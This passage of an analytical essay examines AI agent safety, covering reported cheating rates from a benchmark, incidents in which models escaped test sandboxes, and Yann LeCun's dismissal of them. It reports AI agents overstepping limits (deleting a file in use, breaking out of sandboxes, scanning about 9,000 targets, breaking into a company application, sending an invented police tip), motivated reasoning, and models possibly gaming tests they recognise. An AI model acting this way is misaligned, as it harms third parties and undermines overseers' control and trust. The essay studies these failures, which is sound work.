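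The same goes for the cheating rates in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

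All of these are language models, yet the highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, so how a developer trains and checks a model evidently matters a great deal even within this one kind of agent. Astra is among the most capable models and cheated least, which counts against a simple reading of Byrnes, on which more capable agents should already be more ruthless. However, a low score can also come from a model recognising this sort of test and choosing the answer that would look good, as in examples shown by Højmark and colleagues.

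### LeCun's reading of the incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes this case and three of the company's own. A fourth Anthropic case became known in August.

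LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.

He has a good case about the sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that, in its evaluation partner's set-up, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had given it access. The models also kept to their assignments, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) found no sign in either company's incidents that they were pursuing goals of their own.

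Nobody asked the models to attack real companies, so "exactly what they've been asked to do" goes too far. Anthropic attributes its incidents to poor security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

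LeCun's reading is also hard to reconcile with his own argument for planners. If an agent can do harm by carrying out its task faithfully, then so can a system that can do nothing except accomplish its objective. He would answer that a planner has guardrails, but that leaves open whether predicting consequences would have prevented these incidents.

An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may correctly predict that an attack will succeed, but also predict that nobody will be hurt. The plan then passes a guardrail against harming real people, because the agent plans from a wrong estimate of the current state. Suppose a guardrail forbids any plan with more than a 1% chance of harming a real company, and the agent gives a 0.1% chance that its target is real. If it then sees evidence that is 50 times as likely with a real target as with a simulated one, it should raise its estimate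 to about 4.8%, and the guardrail would stop it. If it explained the evidence away, its estimate would stay at 0.1% and it would carry on.

One of Anthropic's models did stop after it recognised that the account it had reached had nothing to do with the exercise, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application. A language model can thus notice that its assumptions are wrong and act on this.

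In the Hugging Face case, better prediction alone might have made things worse. According to InternetUA, the models were looking for answers to a security test, and an agent that foresees the results of its actions is better at finding a way out of its sandbox. Prediction would have helped only if the objective had penalised leaving. Similarly, in one of the October cases, Claude sent an invented tip to a police department. Foreseeing that the police would receive it would have prevented this only if Claude also counted that as a bad result.

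### Comparisons that nobody can make yet

No general-purpose planner of LeCun's kind exists, so Gray Swan can't measure how often one cheats, and nobody can repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on one. Existing planners push blocks and move cups. They have never had the chance to deceive a supervisor or break out of a sandbox, so their clean record is no evidence of whether a capable planner would. A fair comparison would also need agents of equal ability, since an agent that can't find a software flaw can't exploit it.

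No leading agent is a pure imitator either, because developers add reinforcement learning to all of them. The closest substitute for comparing a pure planner with a pure imitator is to compare versions of one model at different stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did.

Researchers could already run a smaller test. They could have the same language model act in Gray Swan's scenarios both directly and through a planner like WebDreamer that predicts the result of each proposed action and rejects any that break a written rule. A third version, with an ordinary classifier checking the actions without predicting their results, would show whether any improvement came from foreseeing consequences or just from having a check. The experiment would test LeCun's claim that a guardrail on predicted outcomes makes an agent safer than training alone, though not his full design, because a language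 model would supply the predictions.
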